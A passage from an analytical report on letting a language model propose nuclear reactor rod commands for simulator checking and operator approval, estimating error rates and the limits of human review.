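A worse controller increases λ. If the policy caused ten shutdown demands a year instead of one, failed shutdowns would be ten times as frequent. The Illinois test cannot rule out a rate of about one severe excursion a year, as calculated earlier. If each excursion required a shutdown, a plant that previously had one demand a year would have about two.

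Other errors cause damage without triggering the protection system. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) notes that large temperature deviations during routine load-following put components under repeated thermal stress, which can make them fail. A policy that overshoots slightly at every power change could wear out a pipe or heat exchanger over several years. The controller, or something like Argonne's governor, has to prevent this.

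### Letting the model propose and a person approve

Lee and colleagues suggest a near-term role in which the model only proposes commands. An operator could then compare several candidates before approving one. The model can produce dozens in seconds, so the operator would have alternatives if the first one failed in the simulator.

The simulator check would catch invalid text, positions outside the rods' range, and commands that miss the requested power in the simulator. If the checking simulator were KOMODO, it would have caught all 53 misses in the main test, because KOMODO is deterministic. If 14% of candidates for small changes fail, independently of one another, three candidates would all fail about 0.3% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, since the model may repeat its mistake.

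If a simulator checks every command, though, it is less clear why the plant needs a language model. A simple program could try the middle of bank 2's range, check whether the resulting power was too high or too low, and keep halving the remaining range. If power always rises as the bank withdraws, this would find the best of 181 positions in about eight simulator runs. Large reductions might need a similar search with bank 1. The study doesn't compare the model with such a search, so it doesn't show that the model's proposals save time or give better results.

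The check cannot catch errors that the checking simulator shares with the training simulator. In the earlier table, a reactor with rods 10% stronger and feedback 10% weaker than simulated ended at 63.3% power after a request for 70%. The checking simulator would predict exactly 70%, so the operator would approve the command. A different simulation program would help only if its data on the rods and fuel were also independent.

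Two changes would make the check more useful. The simulator could run each command with a range of rod and feedback strengths. With both varied by 10%, the predicted power for that request would range from 63.3% to 75.5%, which would show the operator that a single large movement is risky. The operator could also reduce power in smaller steps. After a first request for 90%, the power would settle at 87.8%, and the difference would reveal the simulator's error before the larger movements began.

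Human approval adds little if the reviewer relies on the same simulated result. The model's proposals come with no measure of confidence, so the reviewer may have no other information to judge them by. Suppose 2.65% of proposals are bad, as in the main test, and the simulator check misses a tenth of the bad ones. At two power changes a day, about two bad commands a year would reach the reviewer. A reviewer who caught half of these would approve about one a year, and a reviewer who always deferred to the simulator would approve both.

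Reviewers can catch more only if they have information that the simulator lacks, such as a record showing that a rod bank has been moving slowly. Plant managers could also measure reviewers' miss rate by inserting deliberately bad proposals into training exercises. If reviewers caught 60 out of 60, the bound used earlier for clean tests would put their miss rate below about 5%, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to the kinds of mistake in the exercises, and only if reviewers were as alert on an ordinary night shift as in training.
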